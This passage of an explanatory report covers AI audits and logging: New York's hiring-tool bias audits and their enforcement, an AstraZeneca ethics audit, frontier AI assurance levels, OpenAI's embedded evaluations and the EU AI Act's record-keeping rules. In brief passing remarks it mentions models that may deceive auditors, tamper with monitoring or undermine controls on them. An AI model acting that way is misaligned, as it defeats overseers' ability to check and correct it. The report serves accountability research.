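Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of their 116 audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and the nine low ones in that study could have come from as many as nine of its 13 distinct reports. In the 116 audits, every low ratio involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

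The reports had other faults that would frustrate a reviewer:

| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| 86% of audits gave no identifiable date of first use | Nobody can tell whether the employer used the tool before auditing it |
| 54% had at least one ratio above 1 | The auditor had not compared every group with the most-selected one |
| 16% of reports used test data in place of real applicants | The results may have nothing to do with the tool's effect on job seekers |
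| Of 25 reports from 2023, only 13 had an identifiable successor in 2024 | Employers may have stopped using the tool or missed the annual audit |

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) allows test data when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will usually be similar for every group, even if the real tool's scores are not.

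Employers may also rely on an audit that pools applicants from several companies. Suppose one employer's software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. If the supplier adds data from other employers whose software selected 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, the pooled ratio is 0.96. The first employer could post that figure, and readers couldn't work out its own ratio. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. They suspect that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington included results from the same analyses.

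Comparing annual audits could show whether a tool was getting better or worse, but some employers overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. The reports also often omitted the tool's version number, so if the ratio for women rose from 0.7 to 0.9 between two audits, a reader couldn't tell whether the supplier had improved the software or different people had applied.

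### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. The staff also found that DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when making these judgements.

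DCWP relied mostly on complaints to find offenders, and Hoodline (2026) reports that the agency received only two about hiring tools in the period. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline by posing as complainants, and three-quarters of their calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline also failed to record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The number of complaints received is therefore a poor measure of how many people tried to complain. Most job seekers also wouldn't know they had grounds for a complaint, since the employer decides whether to tell them that it uses software.

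Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the City Council in June that DCWP was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the administration which passed the law had given it no new resources. In response to the Comptroller, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations.

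The agency refused to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding offenders without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals undermine its claim about compliance, because it has little basis for saying violations are uncommon if it doesn't look for them. This account comes from Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

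*Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since increased DCWP's budget and staff, and that the department has a new research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) describes Levine's strategy as enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies. WilmerHale advises employers to list their automated hiring tools now and decide in advance which records to preserve if DCWP contacts them.

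A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. The only related measure that has become law, New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. It does not change private employers' audit duties.

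### Lawsuits over individual rejections

A bias audit describes groups, so a rejected applicant can't learn from it why the software scored her as it did, or whether it scored her at all. Two lawsuits that Mills describes could give applicants access to more information. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a company that supplies hiring software can itself face discrimination claims. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether a supplier's scores fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If they do, applicants might gain rights over their hiring scores like those Dana Reyes has over her credit report.

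Claims against a supplier depend on records that no single employer holds. If a person applied to 100 companies through the same software and suspected that it had rejected him each time because of his age, each employer could show only its own decision. To test the suspicion, a court would need the supplier's record of which applications the software scored, the version and settings in use, each score and cut-off, and the results by age. It would also need each employer's record of whether a recruiter looked at the application before rejecting it. The published summary of a bias audit contains none of this, and New York's rule lets the employer remove even the summary six months after it stops using the tool. The applicant-level data behind an audit should be kept for at least as long as an applicant has to sue.

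California has been moving towards rights for individual workers. According to Mills, a state bill, SB 947, would ban employers from using AI alone to fire or discipline workers and would require a notice of the worker's data rights after each decision. The governor had until 30 September 2026 to sign it. The state has also increased its scrutiny of software that screens job candidates, following reports of racial bias, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

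### Should the audit be narrow?

There are good reasons to make every auditor calculate the same few numbers. Auditors who could choose their own measures might pick flattering ones. Standard measures are also easy to calculate, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that automates the calculations the law requires. Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits only because the audits were supposed to contain the same figures.

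The New York rule is not standardized enough to deliver all of these benefits. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that it lets auditors decide how to access the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The ratios above 1 suggest that auditors did not agree on the comparison group. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a central public collection of audits, permanent copies of old audits, and a machine-readable format that includes the tool's version number and the dates of the data. These changes would make the existing calculation far more useful without broadening it.

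Critics also object that the audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research on how industry lobbying shaped the law, including its omission of disability, age and pregnancy. Age would be easy to add, since an auditor could compare applicants over and under 40 with the same formula. Disability is harder because a tool may disadvantage people with one particular disability. Software that scores video interviews might penalise people who stammer, but they would be a small fraction of all disabled applicants, many of whom would not have disclosed a disability. The ratio for disabled applicants as a whole could be close to 1 even if the tool rejected nearly everyone with a stammer. To find this, an auditor would have to test the tool with people who stammer and check what happened to applicants who asked for an alternative.

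An impact ratio also doesn't measure how well the software chooses employees. A program that picked candidates at random would usually have ratios close to 1 for every large group. A low ratio might come from a requirement that is necessary for the job or from one that is unrelated to it. To distinguish these cases, the employer has to record what the tool measures and why the job requires it, and later compare the scores with how well the people it hired performed. As with refused loans, the employer will have no performance data for the people it rejected.

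The law is more defensible as a minimum standard than as a certificate of fairness, but some companies have used it as the latter. Gerchick and colleagues quote a software supplier that credited its audit with "ensuring" that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". They could not find in the public version of that audit how many applicants were in each group or whether data on any applicants' sex or race was missing.

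## Ethics audits: AstraZeneca's review of its AI governance

An *ethics audit* compares what an organisation does with the principles it has announced. The auditors ask whether those principles have shaped any decisions, who is responsible for each system, and what happens when an employee raises a concern. They are looking for problems that a bias audit can miss. For example, an employer could publish a bias audit with an impact ratio of 1 for every group even if nobody in the company had the authority to switch the software off. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe an ethics audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, which they observed from the inside for 12 months.

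### Fourteen weeks of interviews and documents

AstraZeneca had more than 76,000 employees and used AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published five principles, which said that AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". Staff then wrote an online playbook for developers and a compliance document that broke each principle into more concrete statements. The company also set up a board to review high-risk uses and an internal advice service. Each business area could design its own procedures, as long as they fitted the principles.

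In the last quarter of 2021, outside auditors spent 14 weeks checking how far AstraZeneca had put the principles into practice. The preprint of the study identifies them only as a "leading professional services firm", because the researchers had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The company's internal audit department coordinated the work. The auditors reviewed overall governance and examined selected projects in depth. The audit took about 2,000 person-hours, or three to four people working full time throughout.

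The auditors interviewed key decision-makers and read a sample of documents. They did not review code or data sets, or test any model's outputs. Their evidence was therefore limited to information about procedures and what staff said and wrote about their models. One employee told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because a company will show outsiders its procedures more readily than its confidential data, and because better procedures can improve systems not yet built. But they concede that such an audit can't verify claims about a system's effects over time. Under the fairness principle, for example, AstraZeneca committed to using "robust, inclusive datasets". An auditor could confirm that a team had a rule about including older patients and had signed a form saying it followed the rule, but couldn't tell from the form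 whether the model worked for people over 75.

### What made the audit hard

Staff disagreed about what counted as AI. The internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to long-established methods. One manager insisted that the team did only large-scale analytics, not AI projects. The playbook addressed this with examples. Its rules cover an automated test that helps assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data. Each system covered by the rules counts as low, medium or high risk, depending on the harm it could do and how far it acts without human judgement.

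The examples helped managers classify their own systems, but the company still had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business areas to choose the projects for in-depth review. This is probably the audit's most serious weakness after the lack of testing. Managers asked to pick a project will tend to offer a well-documented one, even if they have nothing to hide. If the auditors had drawn projects at random from a complete list, their findings would also have been evidence about the projects they didn't review.

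The business areas also understood risk differently. Research staff tended to think of harm to patients, and commercial staff of financial or contractual problems. The company had spent more than six months formulating the principles and another year embedding them, yet some parts of the company didn't know about the compliance document when the audit took place.

Outside suppliers were another obstacle. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, a participant said that the external partner had the data and that attempts to get access had failed. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company audits only the systems it builds itself, its teams may outsource the sensitive ones. They recommend adding ethical criteria to the company's existing purchasing rules.

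The auditors asked open questions instead of using a yes-or-no checklist, and one of them said the richest information came from follow-up questions. That is plausible, but open answers are harder to compare between teams or years. A later auditor can use them only if the notes include each question, the answer and any supporting documents.

Mökander and Floridi set out to describe these difficulties, not to measure whether the audit changed any AI system. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, and its employees co-wrote a companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024). The reported difficulties are the more credible part of the account because neither the company nor the researchers had much reason to exaggerate them.

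### The records an ethics audit needs

Suppose that Dana Reyes's lender has published a principle that it treats applicants fairly. In February, a few weeks before her refusal, a loan officer warns that the model seems to copy the decisions in the past cases it receives. An auditor who wants to know whether the principle made any difference needs five records:

| Record | In the lender's case | What the auditor can check |
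|---|---|---|
| Principle | The promise of fairness, and the document that applies it to loan software | Whether staff had a standard they could apply |
| Risk classification | High, because refusals affect people's finances, with the name of whoever decided this | Whether similar systems got the same rating |
| Objection | The officer's warning of 10 February, in her own words | Whether the lender knew of the problem before it refused Reyes |
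| Decision with reasons | On 20 February the risk committee keeps the system running because officers confirm every refusal | Who decided, and whether the reason was sound |
| Follow-up | Engineers must test the model without the past decisions by 31 March | Whether they ran the test, and what changed as a result |

The auditor can test the committee's reason, but only by reading the decision records as well as its minutes. If the records show that officers overturned three of the model's last 800 refusals, their confirmation was probably not much of a safeguard.

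The officer's original wording matters because a manager's summary might soften it. An empty register of objections could mean that nobody saw a problem or that nobody dared to report one. To find out which, the auditor would have to interview staff in private and compare the register with customers' complaints.

### The internal audit method of Raji and colleagues

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, propose a longer list of documents. All but one of them worked at Google, and they designed the method for a company's own employees to use before launching a product. It has five stages:

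| Stage | Main documents | Nearest equivalent at AstraZeneca |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Statement of principles, product requirements, ethical review of the intended use, assessment of its social impact | Published principles and risk ratings |
| Mapping | List of the people involved, interview notes, first analysis of how the product might fail | Interviews, but no full list of systems |
| Collecting documents | Checklist of required documents, model cards, descriptions of the data sets | A sample of documents |
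| Testing | Results of deliberate attempts to make the system fail, chart of risks by likelihood and severity | None |
| Reflection | Plan for fixing problems, design history file, summary report | Feedback to the company on its governance |

One of their invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The description of the training data shows that about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or younger. According to the failure analysis, the booth may also not work for some autistic people, or for people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less usual. Tests then measure how often it fails for such groups, and the company decides to retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off by default. AstraZeneca's auditors could have learned about a similar imbalance by asking, but not how many errors it caused. In a second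 example, the company might cancel a tool that screens for child abuse, which is easier to do before launch than after.

Raji and colleagues borrowed the *design history file* from makers of medical devices. It collects the other documents so that a later reader can reconstruct the key decisions, and they describe it as support for an audit trail. But they also let auditors write missing documents retrospectively, or have the team write them. Such documents need to show their true date and author, like any explanation that staff write after the event. The method has no separate record of employees' objections, or of whether the engineers completed the plan for fixing problems.

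### Can an ethics audit change anything?

An ethics audit might improve a company's reputation without changing its products. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can become an act of "reputation management". *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that these audits tend to lack robust involvement of the people affected, measurement of success and reporting to outsiders. AstraZeneca's audit had at least the last of these weaknesses, because its intended readers were the company's own decision-makers.

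The prospect of the audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave business areas a reason to develop procedures. One interviewee worried that preparing for the audit was taking up too much attention. Nobody measured whether these procedural changes made any model safer or fairer.

A company can best answer the objection by making its ethics audit testable. It can publish the criteria beforehand, hire auditors who don't depend on its goodwill, and give every problem an owner and a deadline. Next year's auditor could check whether a remedy such as "Test the model without the past decisions by 31 March" had been carried out, but couldn't do the same for "Promote a culture of fairness." AstraZeneca published its principles and used an outside firm, but Mökander and Floridi describe no public list of remedies.

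An outside firm's independence is still open to question if the company chooses and pays it, because the firm may hope for another contract. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues write in *Auditing LLMs* that operational independence helps make an evaluation objective and professional. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would forbid payment that depends on the result and bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and the companies they audit. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. That limit would be hard to apply to leading AI developers because there are so few of them, which is a good reason to look for another source of payment.

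### Assurance levels for leading developers

Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026, alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit institute that Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, had founded. It concerns *frontier* developers, whose models are at most a year behind the best. Auditors would examine the company's decisions and security as well as its models, at one of four *AI Assurance Levels*:

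| Level | Duration and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to models' internals, decision records, staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
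| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and staff | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; surprise inspections and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

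The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. In January, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Fortune (2026) describes level 1 as similar to the outside testing that AI companies already arrange.

At level 2, auditors would read release checklists, decision records and logs of concerns staff passed up to managers, then ask employees whether practice matched policy. They would also repeat a sample of the company's model tests. AstraZeneca's auditors did something like the document review and interviews, but their audit included no tests, so it would not even reach level 1.

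Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to be recorded with the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to expire when these change. A test of a model may be out of date within days, while an audit of procedures might stay accurate for a year.

### What companies have tried since January

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies instead of individual products. Participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential information METR could publish, so readers of the public report can't tell what the companies held back.

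In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

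NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but welcomes the choice of evaluators. He notes that the main readers of Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's researchers, which makes the arrangement look more like contract work than an audit.

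Under the independence terms that Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

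The rule on employees matters little for a test that Apollo can rerun, but it would severely restrict an ethics audit, because conversations with staff are often the only evidence of how managers handled an objection. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models and safeguards, so they omit nearly the opposite of what AstraZeneca's audit omitted.

More audits should follow. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Both commitments are voluntary. The companies have set no date for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

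## Regulatory logging: the EU AI Act and its draft standards

The companies that agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 are not legally required to do so. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes record-keeping compulsory for some AI systems. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most regulation elsewhere.

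The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assists robotic surgery, and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. If Dana Reyes had applied in the EU, the software that refused her would be high-risk.

Her lender would have two sets of duties under the Act, as both provider and deployer of the loan-screening system. An organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is the system's provider, even if nobody else uses it. The lender did this when it combined another company's language model with its own lending policy, prompt and archive of past cases. The company that supplies the language model has separate duties as the provider of a *general-purpose model*.

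### When the duties start

The duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in lending and hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The duties for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules now start on 2 August 2028. The preamble to the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations as reasons for changing the Act.

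According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 comes under the duties only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan for when it first checked the system against the Act, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose.

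A lender that started using its system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging rules for years. Replacing the language model might end the exemption, while rewording a sentence in the prompt probably would not. A regulator would need a history of the changes to decide whether the exemption had ended, but the Act does not require the lender to log them until one of them is substantial. A sensible lender would keep the history anyway, because it might have to defend its claim to be exempt.

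### What the system must log

The Act's *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. It must also help the provider monitor the system after launch and the deployer monitor it in use.

The founder of the company AGLedger argues that, because recording must be automatic, records that staff reconstruct afterwards would not comply (Data Governance Signal, *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty*). Although this is a company founder's argument, it follows from the wording.

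For most systems, Article 12 gives no list of fields. It makes an exception for *remote biometric identification*, such as software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist:

| Minimum record | What a reviewer can establish | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | When the system was searching | How many people it scanned |
| Reference database | Which watchlist the operator used | Who was on the list that day |
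| Input that produced a match | Whether the face resembles the person on the list | The people the system failed to recognise |
| People who verified the result | Whom to question | What they concluded, and why |

Suppose a camera at a railway station scans 20,000 faces and reports 12 matches, and officers find that nine are wrong. If they record their conclusions, a reviewer can calculate that 25% of the matches were right. She can't calculate what share of the wanted people the system recognised, because the operator doesn't have to keep the faces that produced no match. Hospitals have the same problem with unrecognised sepsis, but here the gap is worth accepting because filling it would mean storing the faces of thousands of people whom nobody suspects. The police could instead measure missed matches with volunteers.

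Even the start and end times may be of little use to a reviewer. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines a period of use as one continuous stretch in which the system is active and identifying people. A camera that ran without a break for 30 days could have just one start and end time.

### Logs for six months, documents for ten years

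The Act treats logs and documents very differently:

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs under its control | Six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it |
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Provider | Ten years from launch |
| Quality management documents (Articles 17 and 18) | Provider | Ten years from launch |
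| Monitoring plan (Article 72) | Provider, as part of the technical documentation | Ten years from launch |

The provider must write the technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the system's purpose, versions and design, the training data, human oversight arrangements, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. It must also cover the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, how the provider manages risks, and changes made during the system's life.

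After six months, a regulator might therefore have a full account of how the lender designed its system but no record of what the system did. The ten years also start when the system launches rather than when it is retired, so if the lender used it for nine years, the minimum period would end only a year after the last refusals.

Other laws can set longer or shorter periods for logs. Banks and similar firms must keep their AI logs as part of the records required by financial services law, so a bank may have to keep them well beyond the six-month minimum. A small company using hiring software might have no such rule.

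The phrase "under its control" creates another gap, because the lender can meet its retention duty without having the supplier's record of which language model version answered on 3 March.

### What the language model's supplier must document

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them with the others. Under Article 53, the supplier must document the model's design, training process and test results, the origin of its training data, and the computing power and energy it used. On request, the supplier must give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content.

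Article 53 doesn't require developers to keep a diary of the training run, as Meta's engineers did, or to record which version answered each request. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other builders, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. Ai2's OLMo models would presumably qualify for this exemption, although Ai2 already publishes far more than the Act requires.

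Developers of models with systemic risk must also track, document and report serious incidents. According to Data Governance Signal, the AI Office sent its first information requests under the Act in October 2026, after the incidents involving AI agents.

### The standards behind the law

Companies can meet the Act's requirements in any way they choose, but following *harmonised standards* is safer. CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC write these standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks whether a standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This creates a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities will presume a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

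Only one standard, EN 18286, has reached this stage so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard in support of the Act. It covers the provider's *quality management system*, the procedures and responsibilities by which a company makes sure its products meet requirements. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October.

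Companies may confuse EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001, an older international standard for managing AI. Britain's standards body says that ISO/IEC 42001 deals broadly with how an organisation governs AI, while EN 18286 deals with the quality management that the Act requires for high-risk systems (Lagonsin, 2026, *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*). ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, and Slovenia's standards body published its national edition in May (SIST, 2026, *Information technology*). Becoming a European standard doesn't create a presumption of conformity, because only a reference in the Official Journal can do that. A certificate under either standard would be weak evidence that a particular log contains what an investigator needs.

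Two other standards cover logging itself, and both are unfinished. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects that content to the Act. The European standard also has an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements. By June 2026, the international text had reached its final draft, and the European text had gone to national standards bodies for comment.

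In early December, the entry *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* in StandICT.eu's EU-focused standards repository still listed the international text as a final draft. CEN plans to publish the European standard on 30 May 2027. The Commission referenced EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. At that pace, the logging standard would have legal effect from about the end of August 2027, three months before lenders and employers have to comply.

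CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for speeding up AI standards. If national bodies respond favourably to a draft, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they did this with the logging standard, a well-founded objection to a vague clause would not change the first edition that companies follow.

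Outsiders also have difficulty following the work, and the full drafts cost money. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request seems modest, given that these committees are in effect deciding which records will be available to a rejected applicant's lawyer.

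### How the drafts turn the law into log entries

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft international standard that went to a vote in November 2025, takes a risk-based approach to logging. The provider decides which events its software should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events to log. The draft groups *triggers*, the occurrences that cause the software to write an entry, under ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight.

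In the loan case, a provider might apply them like this:

| Group and trigger | Possible event in the loan case | What the provider must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Operation: user request and its outcome | The system recommends refusing Reyes | Whether to store her details and the three past cases, or only the result |
| Operation: outlier input | An application gives an income of $9 million | How unusual a value must be |
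| Automated monitoring: unwanted bias | Approvals fall for one group of applicants | Which groups to compare, and what gap matters |
| Automated monitoring: model drift | The model refuses more people than at launch | How large a change to log, and over what period |
| Human oversight: intervention | An officer overturns a refusal | Whether to log her confirmations too |
| Human oversight: audit | An auditor samples 100 refusals | How to link her findings to the cases |

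Each entry can contain a time, a source, an event type code, a severity rating and the data themselves. The draft has separate clauses for required and recommended information. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, lists what logs must capture, mostly details of errors: the error's code, severity and impact, the operation that failed, any retries, and whether the system told the user or passed the problem to a person. Logs must also contain times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

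This is useful when software breaks down, but an unfair refusal produces no error code. Reyes's application was processed without a technical error, because the model received valid data and returned an answer in the right format. Her case depends on the triggers for user requests, bias monitoring and human oversight, and on how much the provider decides to store for each.

In the European draft, CEN defines an event more broadly, as a change in a state or in a set of circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. If the lender's policy requires an officer to open the credit file before confirming a refusal, her failure to open it is an event. Ordinary software wouldn't log this unless an engineer had programmed it to look for the omission.

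The draft defines the purpose of the log more narrowly. It describes *traceability* under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or the provider to check that the system ran as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. That is a good definition of a technical trail, but it doesn't mention the applicant, and a log could satisfy it without containing the reasons for any one decision.

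### What "relevant" leaves open

Suppose one European lender logs every application, the model's answer and version, and the officer's action, while another logs software errors, changes to the prompt and a monthly measure of drift. Both could claim to have recorded the relevant events, but the second lender's logs might include Reyes's refusal only as part of a monthly total.

An authority would have a strong reply to the second lender, because discrimination is one of the risks that logs should help to identify under the Act, and nobody can investigate it from error messages and a drift score. But the lender could answer that its separate customer files contain the individual decisions. Article 12 doesn't make clear whether those files are enough.

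There are sensible reasons to leave "relevant" open. A list of events that suited a surgical robot would be useless for a credit model, and according to CEN's international draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Relevance may also change as users and conditions change, and logging everything costs money and can slow the system down. The European draft has a section on continually reassessing which events to log.

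The company that chooses which events to log is also the one the log might incriminate. The drafts' main safeguard against this is written justification. Under the international draft, the technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of those to log. It must also specify how the system responds if its log runs out of memory. Shaw's customers faced a similar choice between stopping an agent and letting it continue without a record.

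This safeguard should help, because the justification must exist before anyone knows which events will embarrass the company, and the provider keeps it for ten years. But it won't make two lenders' logs comparable the way New York's prescribed calculations made bias audits comparable. For systems that make decisions about individuals, the EU could add a short list of what they must log, as it has already done for face recognition.

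### Slow harms and the six-month minimum

If a lender deletes each log entry after exactly six months, the entry for Reyes's refusal on 3 March disappears on 3 September. The entry would still be available for her complaint in June, but not for one in October.

Patterns across many people take longer to find. Suppose the lender approves 70% of applicants overall but 60% of those from a small ethnic minority, who make ten applications a month. After six months, it would have approved 36 of their 60 applications, when the overall rate would give 42. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time, so an auditor couldn't conclude much. After two years, it would have approved 144 of 240, when the overall rate would give 168, and chance would produce a gap at least that large only about once in a thousand times. An auditor with only the last six months of logs might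 never have enough evidence.

Six months would also have been too short for the January break-in that Anthropic found in its old transcripts about seven months later.

The European draft from CEN would extend the retention period for some harms. It includes a table of additional requirements that depend on the danger involved. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. This is a better principle than a fixed number of months, but it is hard to apply. Before it has seen such a harm, the provider has to estimate how long one will take to surface. It must also decide whether a refused loan is irreversible. Reyes could borrow elsewhere next month, but if she needed the money for a deposit on a flat, she can't get that flat back. A provider that classed refusals as reversible could keep the logs for only six months.

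Keeping everything for ten years wouldn't solve the problem either, partly because data-protection law limits how long companies may store personal information. A lender could keep monthly totals, such as applications and approvals by group, long after deleting the individual entries. These totals would be enough to find the gap in the example, but they couldn't answer questions nobody had thought of when they were recorded. Totals by ethnic origin, for instance, can't show whether the system also treated older applicants worse.

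### Using sensitive data to test for bias

To compile those totals, the lender needs to know applicants' ethnic origin. The GDPR generally forbids processing this and other *special categories* of data, which include health, religion and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias.

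The Omnibus replaced this with a broader exception, Article 4a, which covers providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The Official Journal of the European Union explains that deployers can also cause bias, and that bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk category. An employer using someone else's hiring software could rely on the exception to test the software for bias itself. The Commission also wanted to relax the legal standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the EU's legislators refused, according to Lewis Silkin.

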